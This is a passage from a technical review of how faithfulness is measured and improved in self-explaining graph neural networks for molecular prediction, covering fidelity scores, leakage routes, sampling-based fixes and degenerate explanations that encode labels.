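Christiansen and colleagues' results contain signs of this. For PIGNN+P on BAMultiShapes, Fid+ and Fid− are both 0.54 for explanations and random subgraphs alike, with no variation between runs, as would happen if the network gave every damaged graph the same label. BBBP may have a similar problem. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) report in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that 483 of the 2,050 compounds in BBBP, or 24 percent, belong to the smaller class. A reasonably accurate network that put every fragment in the larger class would score about 0.24 on both Fid+ and Fid−, whatever the fragments were. The eight random-subgraph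 scores on BBBP all lie between 0.20 and 0.27. PIGNN+P's Fid− of 0.07 on BBBP is therefore good evidence in its favour, because its explanations must have preserved most predictions of the smaller class too.

The objection applies to self-explaining networks too. Although the classifier is trained on explanations, the test runs the whole network again, including the extractor, which has only worked on whole molecules. When the input is $E$, the network computes $g(e(E))$, so the extractor selects an explanation of the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues point out that even if the classifier uses only the explanation, the prediction can change when the extractor selects something else in the altered molecule. A poor score can therefore come from an unstable extractor as well as from a leak. Skipping the extractor wouldn't help, because $g(e(G))$ is the original prediction, so a network without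 a leak would automatically get a perfect Fid−.

The objection is stronger for CAL, because its final prediction uses the whole graph. Tai and colleagues warn that restricting CAL to a subgraph may just make its input more unusual and its fidelity less stable. They report fidelity for completeness but rely mainly on how well the explanation matches the marked atoms, which leaves open whether the network uses those atoms.

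### Removing less, or replacing what was removed

Zheng and colleagues' answer in 2023 was to delete only a little at a time. Their robust fidelity, often written RFid+ and RFid−, works as follows:

1. For RFid+, delete each bond in the explanation with a small probability, such as 10 percent, and keep the complement.
2. For RFid−, delete each bond in the complement with the same probability and keep the explanation.
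3. Repeat this many times (they used 50 samples) and average the change in the prediction.

In the nitro example, 81 percent of the copies made for RFid+ would keep both nitrogen–oxygen bonds. If losing either bond lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, RFid+ is 0.19 × 0.60, or about 0.11, compared with 0.60 for complete removal. RFid+ scores are smaller because most copies are intact, so they can be compared only at the same deletion rate.

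To check whether this helps, Zheng and colleagues created explanations of known quality. They degraded planted motifs by varying amounts, removing up to 90 percent of the correct edges and adding up to 90 percent of the others. Then they calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of edge changes separating an explanation from the correct motif. Fid+ should fall as the explanation gets worse, giving a correlation of −1, and Fid− should rise, giving a correlation of 1. They used two ordinary types of graph network, GCN and GIN, and a mutagenicity dataset they call MUTAG.

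| Dataset and network | Fid+ (ideal −1) | RFid+ (ideal −1) | Fid− (ideal 1) | RFid− (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG, GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs, GIN | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Ordinary fidelity is a good guide to the quality of explanations for the GIN on MUTAG, but it is almost useless for the GCN on the same molecules. The harm done by unfamiliar inputs therefore depends heavily on the network, and a self-explaining network may not behave like either of these. Robust fidelity ranks the explanations correctly in all four cases, but on Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset where the task is to label single points, both kinds of fidelity rank the explanations for the GIN almost exactly backwards.

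Zheng and colleagues calculated the near-perfect correlations separately for each proportion of added edges, because fidelity doesn't account for an explanation's size. The experiment therefore shows that robust fidelity falls when an explanation loses correct edges, but not whether it falls when an explanation gains irrelevant ones.

The later paper *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes two remaining weaknesses. A network may be unreliable even after a small deletion, and a fixed percentage of a large explanation is still a lot to delete. To address both, the evaluator first continues training a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole input, so that the copy adapts to missing parts. The evaluator then calculates robust fidelity on the copy, never deleting more than that share. For a molecule with 25 bonds and $\beta$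 = 0.1, the limit is two bonds, whereas a 50 percent deletion rate without the limit would remove five bonds from a ten-bond explanation.

Because the deletions in training are random, they can't leak information from the explanation, a known risk when a network is retrained on inputs with the highlighted parts removed. Zheng and colleagues tested the method mainly on images, time series and text, using explanations degraded with noise. In one image test, the rank correlation between the explanations' quality, ranked from best to worst, and each method's version of Fid+ should have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. So ordinary fidelity generally gave noisier explanations higher scores, and F-Fidelity was much better but still imperfect. However, the F-Fidelity score describes the further-trained copy, and a chemist wants to know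 about the network that made the prediction. The two may differ in a self-explaining network, because further training could change what its extractor selects.

Another option is to replace the complement. For some of their sufficiency scores, Azzolin and colleagues kept the explanation and joined it with random connections to the complement of another graph in the dataset. The resulting graph has a more normal size, and the prediction should stay the same if it depends only on the explanation. For molecules, random connections can easily give a carbon atom five bonds, so the input may be unfamiliar in a different way. The new complement may also contain its own evidence. If the explained molecule is harmless and the new complement contains a nitro group, the prediction should change.

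Newer papers use milder forms of the same ideas. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) measures sufficiency on random subgraphs that contain the whole explanation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) leaves all the bonds in place and shuffles features among the atoms. It uses the resulting scores only to compare methods under identical conditions, and they would not support much stronger conclusions.

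### Why the scores disagree

All these scores fit one template, which Azzolin and colleagues set out in 2025. An evaluator chooses a set of allowed changes and a way of measuring the difference $d$ between two predictions, then averages that difference over altered graphs $G'$:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } d\big(p(\cdot \mid G),\ p(\cdot \mid G')\big) \text{ over the allowed } G'$$

Changes to the complement test sufficiency, and changes to the explanation test necessity.

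| Score | Measures | Allowed change | Difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unf | sufficiency | set the complement's features to zero | KL divergence |
| Fid− | sufficiency | delete the whole complement | change in the predicted label's probability |
| RFid− | sufficiency | delete random bonds in the complement | same as Fid− |
| Fid+ | necessity | delete the whole explanation | same as Fid− |
| RFid+ | necessity | delete random bonds in the explanation | same as Fid− |

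The name Unf covers more than one test. In the original, the evaluator only sets features to zero, whereas Christiansen and colleagues also deleted the irrelevant atoms and bonds.

Azzolin and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the same explanation can get the best possible score under one choice of allowed changes and the worst possible score under another. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" for any molecule with a nitro group, unless the molecule also has a sulfonic acid group. Given a molecule with a nitro group and no sulfonic acid group, it highlights the nitro group. Deleting other atoms never changes the prediction, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient under deletion. If the evaluator instead replaces those atoms with groups of atoms that all include a sulfonic acid group, every prediction changes and sufficiency is as bad as it can be. The proof likewise needs only one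 graph that contains the explanation and gets a different prediction, because the evaluator can then put all the weight on that graph.

This is a worst case, so Azzolin and colleagues also measured what happens in practice. They used Motif2, a synthetic dataset of 24,000 graphs in which one of three attached shapes determines the label. They compared GSAT with LECI and CIGA, two networks designed to stay accurate when the test graphs differ from the training graphs. The table gives sufficiency, rescaled from 0 to 100 (higher is better), and its spread over five runs.

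| Test graphs | Network | Swap complements and delete edges | Only delete edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training graphs | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| Like the training graphs | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| Like the training graphs | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| Different from the training graphs | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| Different from the training graphs | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| Different from the training graphs | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

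On familiar graphs, LECI ranks first when swaps are allowed and GSAT ranks first when they aren't. The gaps behind this reversal are only two or three points, about the size of the spread, so it may be partly noise. When swaps are allowed, CIGA ranks last on familiar graphs but first on unfamiliar ones, and that change is harder to dismiss as noise. On a dataset of graphs made from images of coloured digits, however, the three networks kept the same ranking throughout.

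CIGA's high score also shows that a network can score well on sufficiency while predicting poorly. On the unfamiliar graphs it got only 46 percent of the labels right, compared with 85 percent for LECI and 75 percent for GSAT. A network that gives the same answer for every graph has perfectly sufficient explanations, whatever it highlights. Sufficiency can also be high when an explanation merely encodes the answer. In 2026 Azzolin and colleagues reported that most faithfulness measures can miss such degenerate explanations, and proposed the extension sufficiency test to detect them.

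Which changes to allow depends on what the explanation is for. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) recommend allowing the widest range of changes for high-stakes uses, and consider simple deletion adequate for low-stakes uses where only minor alterations are likely. They also argue that anyone who publishes a faithfulness score should publish the settings used to compute it, since a developer could otherwise pick the ones that make an explanation look best.

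A perfect sufficiency score may not be possible. Suppose a network calls a molecule harmless because it contains no nitro group. Whatever part the explanation highlights, a chemist can draw a larger molecule that contains both that part and a nitro group, so no highlighted part guarantees the prediction. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the sufficiency that any explainer can reach on a given task. Full sufficiency was impossible on most of the language, protein and molecular datasets it examined. The paper focuses on post-hoc explainers, but the same limits should apply to an extractor, which also selects part of the input. A score like 0.15 would be much easier to interpret if it were reported with this upper limit and with the score of random subgraphs as a lower baseline.

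### Bonds that make no difference

An explanation can also fail by including too much. If a network relies on two bonds and the explanation highlights twenty, a chemist learns little, and a good measure of necessity should give that explanation a lower score than one that highlights only those two. Azzolin and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that Fid+ and RFid+ don't depend on the number of irrelevant edges.

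Their example is a line of points, $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$, and a network with one layer of message passing that predicts a label for $u_1$. With a single layer, only the edge between $u_1$ and $u_2$ can affect the prediction. One explanation highlights just that edge, and another highlights the whole line.

- To calculate Fid+, the evaluator deletes every highlighted edge. In both cases this cuts $u_1$ off from its only neighbour, so the new prediction is the same and so is the score.
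- To calculate RFid+ with a deletion rate of 30 percent, the evaluator deletes the relevant edge in 30 percent of the copies, however many other edges the explanation contains. The score is again the same.

More generally, if $r$ of the highlighted edges matter and the evaluator deletes each highlighted edge with probability $\kappa$, the chance of deleting at least one that matters is $1 - (1-\kappa)^r$. This chance doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant edges.

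The repair is to delete a fixed number of edges, $b$, chosen at random from the explanation. If the explanation has $n$ edges, the chance of hitting at least one that matters becomes

$$1 - \binom{n-r}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

which falls as irrelevant edges are added (Proposition 3). With one relevant edge and $b = 1$, the chance is simply $1/n$: certain for the one-edge explanation, and 10 percent for an explanation with ten edges.

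The number $b$ must not grow with the explanation, or the extra deletions cancel the effect. Nor should it depend on the size of each graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the evaluator randomly deletes from it a number of edges equal to 10 percent of those in the graph. In a graph with 10 edges, one edge is deleted, and there is a 50 percent chance that it is the relevant one. In a graph with 20 edges, two are deleted, so the relevant edge is certain to be deleted, although the explanation hasn't changed. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set $b$ as a share of the average graph size in the whole dataset. F-Fidelity's limit on deletions has a similar effect once it applies, but that limit depends on the size of the individual input.

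The repair was tried on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first keeping the top 30 percent of edges and then the top 90 percent. Both measures run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the explanation is more necessary.

| Measure | Top 30 percent of edges | Top 90 percent of edges |
|---|---|---|
| RFid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Necessity with a fixed number of deletions | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

RFid+ is slightly higher for an explanation that covers nearly the whole graph, while the repaired measure is 20 points lower. The same tendency appears with fewer deletions, and for LECI on LBAPcore, a collection of about 34,000 molecules from laboratory assays.

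In the Motif2 comparison, $b$ was fixed at 30 percent of the average graph, which meant deleting nearly all of the smaller explanation. Choosing $b$ is also difficult for molecules. An average BBBP compound has about 26 bonds, so 30 percent is about eight, four times the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a nitro group. An evaluator would have to delete all of a correct explanation that small, which brings back the unfamiliar inputs that partial deletion was meant to avoid. At 5 percent, the share Azzolin and colleagues used to calculate their overall faithfulness scores, $b$ is a single bond.

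## How does information get round the explanation inside the network?

A self-explaining network is supposed to base its prediction only on its explanation, but in removal tests the highlighted part often did no better than a random one. In their 2025 paper on faithfulness scores, Azzolin and colleagues attribute this partly to how the networks are built. They identify four ways information from outside the explanation can reach the prediction, and give a design rule for preventing each.

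### Four routes on a four-atom chain

Without its hydrogens, 1-chloropropane is a chain of one chlorine followed by three carbons, C1, C2 and C3. If the extractor selects only the bond between C2 and C3, the chlorine is in the complement and should have no effect on the prediction.

We can follow the chlorine by giving it the number 1 and each carbon 0. In each layer, every atom multiplies each neighbour's number by the score of the connecting bond, then adds the results to its own number. If fluorine replaced the chlorine, every number would be zero, so any nonzero number that reaches the prediction reveals the chlorine. The table shows the numbers after two layers.

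| Bond scores, starting at the chlorine | Chlorine | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (no weighting, as in the extractor) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 1 (soft, typical of GSAT) | 1.49 | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 (soft and mostly low) | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 (hard) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One route is for the classifier to reuse the extractor's atom vectors, or embeddings. The extractor has to process the whole molecule before scoring any atoms, so its messages travel at full strength. By the time it selects C2 and C3, the vector for C2 already contains a 1 from the chlorine, and deleting the other atoms then doesn't remove it. The *content features* rule prevents this. Azzolin and colleagues state it on their conference poster as "feed the classifier raw features, not embeddings". The classifier then starts again from 0 for both carbons. Even raw features can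 carry some context, though, because chemists often include an atom's number of neighbours or whether it is in a ring.

Soft scores also let information through, because even a classifier that starts from raw features passes messages along every bond whose score is above zero. With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, C1 receives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in the first layer, and C2 receives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in the second. A later layer can multiply that 0.02 by a learned weight of 50 and recover the original 1. With GSAT's usual score of 0.7 for bonds that don't matter, C2 receives 0.49 and needs hardly any amplification. *Hard scores* prevent this by giving the complement exactly zero.

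Hard scores stop the chlorine's messages, but the chlorine atom still holds its own 1, as the last row of the table shows. If the network sums or averages all four atoms to describe the molecule, that 1 enters the result without crossing a bond. The rule of *explanation readout* limits this final pooling to the atoms in the explanation.

The last route needs a network with non-local aggregation, which lets atoms exchange information without a chain of bonds between them. Such networks commonly use a virtual node, an extra point connected to every atom. In one layer the virtual node collects the chlorine's 1, and in the next it passes the 1 to every atom, including C3, which is too far from the chlorine for ordinary messages to reach in two layers. Scoring the bonds doesn't help because the virtual node's connections are not bonds. The rule here is *local aggregation*, which in practice means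 removing the virtual node.

### Which routes the networks leave open

GISST, GSAT and RAGE all follow the content-features rule but lack hard scores and explanation readout. GISST and RAGE aggregate locally. GSAT can be used with or without a virtual node, and developers choose the version that does better in validation.

GSAT passes when tested on content features, even though its extractor and classifier share most of a network. As Miao and colleagues describe it, the two share the learned function, but the classifier applies it afresh to the weighted graph instead of reusing the vectors that the extractor computed.

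For RAGE, the two missing rules undermine the guarantee that no outside information is used. Luong and colleagues compute each bond's score with a sigmoid, whose output is strictly between 0 and 1. A score can therefore get close to 0 but never reach it, although their diagram of the method shows some bonds with no influence on the classification. They then average the vectors of all the atoms, selected or not.

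GISST scores atom features as well as bonds, but Lin and colleagues give each feature the same score in every atom. The network therefore can't ignore one unselected chlorine without ignoring every chlorine.

### What happened when researchers closed the routes

Azzolin and colleagues added the missing rules and trained the networks again, five times for each version. Their implementations matter for reading the results:

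- For hard scores, the network rounds each score to 0 or 1 when it makes a prediction. Rounding gives training no useful signal about which way to adjust a score, so the updates are calculated as if the scores were still soft.
- For explanation readout, the network multiplies each atom's vector by the average score of its bonds before pooling.

How strict this version of explanation readout is depends on the scores. In the chloropropane example, it reduces the total across all four atoms from 1.23 to 0.14 when the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 1, the total only falls from 3.38 to 2.44. Even with hard scores, some information gets through, because C2 has one selected and one unselected bond and therefore a weight of 0.5. Attaching another unselected atom to C2 would lower its weight to 0.33, so the classifier could still detect that something was attached.

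The table gives accuracy and degree of faithfulness, both out of 100, for a molecular dataset (BBBP) and a synthetic one (Motif2). The researchers calculated faithfulness for the top 30, 60 and 90 percent of bonds and kept the best result.

| Network | BBBP accuracy | BBBP faithfulness | Motif2 accuracy | Motif2 faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 79 ± 4 | 27 ± 8 | 92 ± 1 | 61 ± 1 |
| + explanation readout | 80 ± 2 | 33 ± 4 | 92 ± 1 | 63 ± 1 |
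| + hard scores | 71 ± 1 | 31 ± 9 | 53 ± 2 | 24 ± 5 |
| + both | 73 ± 2 | 33 ± 2 | 57 ± 4 | 37 ± 3 |
| GISST | 84 ± 3 | 23 ± 11 | 92 ± 1 | 53 ± 2 |
| + explanation readout | 85 ± 6 | 27 ± 6 | – | – |
| + hard scores | 83 ± 5 | 19 ± 7 | – | – |
| + both | 81 ± 7 | 15 ± 9 | – | – |
| RAGE | 82 ± 1 | 33 ± 4 | 83 ± 2 | 64 ± 4 |
| + explanation readout | 84 ± 1 | 33 ± 5 | 85 ± 6 | 66 ± 3 |
| + hard scores | 84 ± 2 | 46 ± 2 | 85 ± 1 | 65 ± 2 |
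| + both | 82 ± 1 | 43 ± 3 | 83 ± 4 | 64 ± 4 |

RAGE with hard scores is the clearest success. On BBBP its faithfulness rises from 33 to 46, far more than the spread between runs, and its accuracy doesn't drop. Its faithfulness also rises by 13 points on the synthetic graphs of BAMultiShapes.

GSAT's gain from explanation readout on BBBP, from 27 to 33, is much less certain, because with five runs and spreads of 8 and 4 it is only about one and a half standard errors. GSAT is also a weak predictor on BBBP. About 76 percent of the compounds belong to the larger class, so if the test set has the same balance, a program that always predicted that class would come close to GSAT's 79 percent and beat the version with hard scores.

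Hard scores did the most harm to GSAT on Motif2, cutting accuracy from 92 to 53 percent and faithfulness from 61 to 24. Accuracy on the training graphs was also only about 50 percent, so the network had learned the task poorly, though better than guessing among the three classes. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to the known difficulty of training with exact zeros and recommend more advanced techniques. This is a problem because hard scores are the only one of the four rules that stops messages from crossing unselected bonds.

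The missing GISST results on Motif2 help in interpreting GSAT's faithfulness score. Every point in those graphs has the same features, and GISST scores a bond only from the features at its two ends, so all the bonds get the same score and any selection among them is arbitrary. Azzolin and colleagues left GISST out of a test on a closely related dataset because it can't extract meaningful explanations there. Yet its faithfulness on Motif2 is 53, compared with 61 for GSAT. The two are different networks, so 53 isn't an exact baseline for GSAT, but it suggests that most of GSAT's score doesn't depend on choosing the right bonds, and that an improvement from 61 to 63 therefore means very little.

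On datasets where a small part of the graph might plausibly determine the label, explanation readout improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. Four of the ten improvements were one or two points. The count excludes a text dataset and, more importantly for chemists, the molecular dataset LBAPcore. The researchers repaired LECI, CIGA and GSAT on LBAPcore, and the table shows the resulting faithfulness on unfamiliar molecules.

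| Network | No repair | Explanation readout | Hard scores | Content features | Local aggregation | All its repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 43 ± 5 | 46 ± 2 | 24 ± 1 | – | 31 ± 3 | 21 ± 1 |
| CIGA | 33 ± 2 | 9 ± 6 | – | 3 ± 1 | 34 ± 8 | 23 ± 10 |
| GSAT | 40 ± 6 | 32 ± 3 | 28 ± 1 | – | 44 ± 2 | 38 ± 3 |

Six of the nine single repairs made faithfulness worse, and so did all three combinations. Azzolin and colleagues suspect that no small part of these molecules determines the label. The networks' explanations tended to give nearly equal scores across the whole molecule, and an ordinary network without explanations was about as accurate. If the evidence is spread throughout the molecule, forcing the classifier to rely on one part makes it ignore some of that evidence.

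CIGA is the only one of these networks that sometimes reuses the extractor's embeddings, so it provides the only test of content features. Besides causing the collapse on LBAPcore, the change raised CIGA's faithfulness from 38 to 49 on Motif2. On graphs made from images of coloured digits, it raised faithfulness from 36 to 49 but lowered accuracy from 23 to 13 percent. Adding LECI's three missing rules improved both measures on the digits, raising faithfulness from 48 to 61 and accuracy from 26 to 75 percent.

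These comparisons can't fully isolate the effect of the leaks, because every repair involves training a new network, which may learn to use different evidence. Faithfulness also depends on necessity, which closing a leak doesn't necessarily improve. The experiments show that the rules can matter a good deal, but not that adding them reliably makes an explanation of a molecule more faithful.

### The prediction for an average subgraph

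Soft scores cause another problem even if the complement carries no useful information. Many designs treat a score as the probability that a bond belongs to the explanation. A molecule with scored bonds then represents a whole collection of possible subgraphs, some more likely than others. The natural prediction is the classifier's average output over that collection. Chen and colleagues call this average the subgraph multilinear extension:

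$$\mathbb{E}[g(S)] = \sum_{S \subseteq G} g(S) \prod_{b \in S} p_b \prod_{b \notin S} (1 - p_b)$$

Here $S$ is a possible subgraph of the molecule $G$, $g$ is the classifier, and $p_b$ is the score of bond $b$. The two products give the probability of drawing exactly the bonds in $S$. A molecule with 26 bonds has about 67 million such subgraphs, so nobody calculates the sum directly. As a shortcut, networks usually weight each bond by its score and run the classifier once. The weighted molecule is the average of all the subgraphs, so the shortcut computes $g(\mathbb{E}[S])$, the prediction for the average subgraph, instead of the average prediction defined by the formula.

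To see the difference, suppose each nitrogen–oxygen bond in a nitro group has a score of 0.6, and the classifier outputs 1, meaning "toxic", if the total weight of the two bonds is more than 1, and 0 otherwise. For an actual subgraph, the classifier outputs 1 only if both bonds are present.

| Subgraph | Probability | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bonds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 2 | 1 |
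| Exactly one bond | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither bond | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The average output is 0.36, which favours "not toxic". In the weighted molecule the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the output is 1 and the network predicts "toxic" with full confidence. Yet almost two thirds of the subgraphs its scores describe would get the opposite answer.

The two calculations always agree only if the classifier is linear in the scores. Chen and colleagues prove that a network with more than one layer is not, even if its layers only add and multiply by fixed weights. With two layers, a message can cross a bond and come back. If the bond's score is 0.6, the message in the weighted molecule is multiplied by 0.6 twice, which leaves 0.36 of it. In the random subgraphs, the bond is present 60 percent of the time and the message then returns in full, so the average is 0.6. Lin and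 colleagues call GISST's output for the weighted graph the network's "expected output", but this is not generally true.

To test whether a network's predictions depend on which bonds the extractor favours, Chen and colleagues replaced the extractor's scores with random ones that had a similar average and spread. They recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved, a measure they call counterfactual fidelity. On BA-2Motifs and a mutagenicity dataset, GSAT's predictions moved only a third to a half as much as those of a simulated network that averaged over sampled subgraphs, as one would expect if much of the molecule reached the classifier whatever the scores were. However, a network that reacted erratically to every change would also have high counterfactual fidelity, so a high value is not enough to establish faithfulness.

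### Sampling subgraphs instead

To fix this, Chen and colleagues designed GMT, which has two versions. GMT-lin applies the scores in only one round of message passing and leaves the bonds unweighted in the others, so that no score is applied to the same message twice. GMT-sam draws several random subgraphs according to the scores, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs. Drawing more subgraphs brings the result closer to the true average, although too many can make training harder.

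GMT-lin corrects the average but leaks more information. In chloropropane with bond scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the chlorine's number reaches C1 at full strength in the unweighted round. If the weighted round comes last, C2 ends up with 0.2 instead of 0.02. GMT-sam is closer to the hard-scores rule because each bond in a sample is either present or absent, but a bond with a score of 0.1 still appears in a tenth of the samples.

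GMT-sam trains its extractor, freezes it, and then trains a new classifier on its output, so a prediction no longer requires many samples. The table shows how well the explanations matched the marked bonds, as AUROC in percent. Spurious-Motif is a synthetic dataset in which one of three shapes determines the label, while the rest of the graph is misleadingly correlated with the label during training. The number after the dataset's name is the strength of that correlation.

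| Dataset | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.9 ± 0.5 | 98.4 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.1 |
| Mutagenicity data | 99.4 ± 1.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.5 | 74.5 ± 4.5 | 76.1 ± 6.4 | 85.5 ± 2.4 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.7 | 73.0 ± 6.4 | 76.5 ± 5.6 | 84.7 ± 2.4 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.9 | 65.3 ± 4.4 | 80.6 ± 2.6 | 73.5 ± 5.3 |

There was little room for improvement on the two easy datasets, but the gain on Spurious-Motif is large. Even so, at a correlation of 0.5, only 57 percent of GMT-sam's five top-scoring edges belong to the correct shape, up from 47 percent for GSAT. On SynMol, a set of molecules with three-dimensional coordinates, GMT-lin scored 96.2, compared with 89.2 for the best earlier method.

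AUROC measures plausibility, though, and the case for GMT is about faithfulness. Both versions of GMT also had higher counterfactual fidelity than GSAT on Spurious-Motif, which is more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison on real molecules in their main experiments. GMT-sam predicted activity against HIV only slightly more accurately than GSAT, with a label AUROC of 77.2 compared with 76.1.

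The new classifier accounts for much of GMT-sam's improvement in prediction. On Spurious-Motif at 0.5, the classifier trained alongside GMT-sam's extractor got 47 percent of the labels right, and its replacement got 60 percent. GSAT stayed at 47 percent when given a new classifier, so GMT-sam's extractor must have been passing on more useful information than GSAT's, but its first classifier hadn't made good use of it.

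### When the selection changes

If a network followed all four rules perfectly, its classifier would receive only the selected atoms and bonds, but the extractor would still have chosen them based on the whole molecule.

Suppose a molecule has a nitro group, a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) and, some distance away, a chlorine that has nothing to do with toxicity. The extractor gives the nitro group 0.52 and the hydroxyl group 0.50, and keeps whichever scores higher. The classifier receives the nitro group and predicts "toxic". If bromine replaces the chlorine, the extractor's vectors all shift slightly and the scores become 0.49 and 0.51. The classifier then receives the hydroxyl group and predicts "harmless". An atom outside the explanation has reversed the prediction without sending the classifier any message, so none of the four rules could have prevented it. Azzolin and colleagues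 proved in 2026 that, with hard scores, a network can even use the choice of subgraph as a code for the label.

Azzolin and colleagues describe what would be enough for perfect faithfulness. The explanation would be sufficient if the extractor returned the same explanation whenever only the complement changed, and the classifier used only that explanation. It would also be necessary if the classifier gave a different output for every different input, because any change to the explanation would then change the output. They regard this as a conceptual blueprint more than a practical design, partly because it is doubtful whether training can produce such a classifier.

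The demand on the extractor is also too strong for many tasks. If a chemist adds a nitro group to the complement of a harmless molecule, a good extractor should select it. The extractor should ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones, but training it to do so requires knowing which changes are irrelevant. Azzolin and colleagues suggest training on altered copies of graphs, or on changes chosen to disrupt the network, but leave both for future work.

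GISST's extractor is already nearly stable, because a bond's score depends only on its own two atoms. For the same reason, it can't distinguish two bonds that look alike but sit in different surroundings. With hard scores and explanation readout added, GISST follows all four rules, at least as the researchers implemented them, but its faithfulness on BBBP was still only 15 ± 9. This doesn't refute the argument, since low necessity would also lower the score. The evaluators also tested the top 30, 60 or 90 percent of bonds, which may not be the same bonds that the network had selected with its hard scores.

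## Can an explanation encode the answer without giving the reasons?

Even if a network's classifier receives only the selected atoms, the extractor can use its choice of atoms as a code for the label. For example, it might select a carbon atom whenever it detects a nitro group and a hydrogen atom whenever it doesn't. The classifier then needs to learn only that carbon means "mutagenic" and hydrogen means "harmless". Its predictions will be accurate, but a chemist looking at the highlighted carbon will learn nothing about nitro groups.

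### Codes in text and images

Researchers described this failure in text several years before they studied it in graphs. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, examined networks that select a few words from a text and predict its label from those words alone. They called the failure degeneration. In their example, the extractor selects the first word of every text with one label and the last word of every text with the other, so the position of the selected word reveals the label, whatever the word is.

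To look for degeneration in practice, they trained a separate predictor on the words that the extractor had left out of beer reviews, which were labelled positive or negative about the beer's appearance. One network's classifier was right 87.0 percent of the time using about eight selected words, and the separate predictor was right 85.8 percent of the time using the rest. When they removed random words instead, accuracy on the remaining words was only 83.1 percent. The extractor had therefore removed less of the evidence than a random choice would have. This network was especially prone to the problem because its extractor received a predicted label as an extra input.

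The signs were weaker in an older network without that input. It tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown", and Yu and colleagues suspect that it used some colours as a code for positive reviews and others for negative ones. But colour can also be a real reason to like or dislike how a beer looks.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. The explanation method L2X selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its classifier identified the digit with 96 percent accuracy. One pixel can't show which of ten digits an image contains, so the pixel's position must have encoded the answer. The paper also proves that the training objective favours this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, an extractor and a classifier trained together with a penalty on the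 number of features selected do best by selecting at most one feature.

They also describe a partial version of the failure, which is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, the model uses a heart scan; otherwise it uses a chest X-ray. The extractor can select the right scan and leave out the troponin result, because the choice of scan already indicates which rule the classifier should apply. Everything in the explanation matters to the prediction, but the explanation omits the test that determined which scan to use.

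### Anchor sets

In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues showed that the losses of several self-explaining graph networks also allow an explanation to encode the answer without giving the reasons. Their argument uses an *anchor set*, which contains one node for each label, all present in every graph. The presence of these nodes therefore carries no information about the label. In a dataset of organic molecules that includes hydrogens, one carbon and one hydrogen would nearly be an anchor set.

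Their Theorem 1 rests on these conditions:

- A fixed rule $\phi$ determines the correct label of every graph.
- An anchor set exists, with a node $z_y$ for each label $y$.
- The extractor gives every node one of two scores: 1 if it selects the node, and otherwise 0 or, in GSAT, the preset value $r$.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

The theorem states that the following extractor and classifier then achieve the lowest possible average loss over all the graphs that the data source could produce:

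$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)} \qquad\qquad g(z_y) = y$$

The extractor predicts the correct label and selects that label's anchor node, and the classifier maps the node back to the label. The proof relies on this minimizing both parts of the training loss. The prediction error is zero because every prediction is correct, and the size penalty is as small as possible because the explanation is a single node and can't be empty. In SMGNN, for example, the penalty for selecting one node in a graph of $n$ nodes is $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

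The theorem covers GSAT, SMGNN, CAL, GMT-lin and LRI, which has the same loss as GSAT. It doesn't cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the graph. For GSAT, the theorem depends heavily on the condition that the explanation can't be empty. If every atom scored the preset 0.7, the penalty would be zero, and the classifier would still receive most of the molecule.

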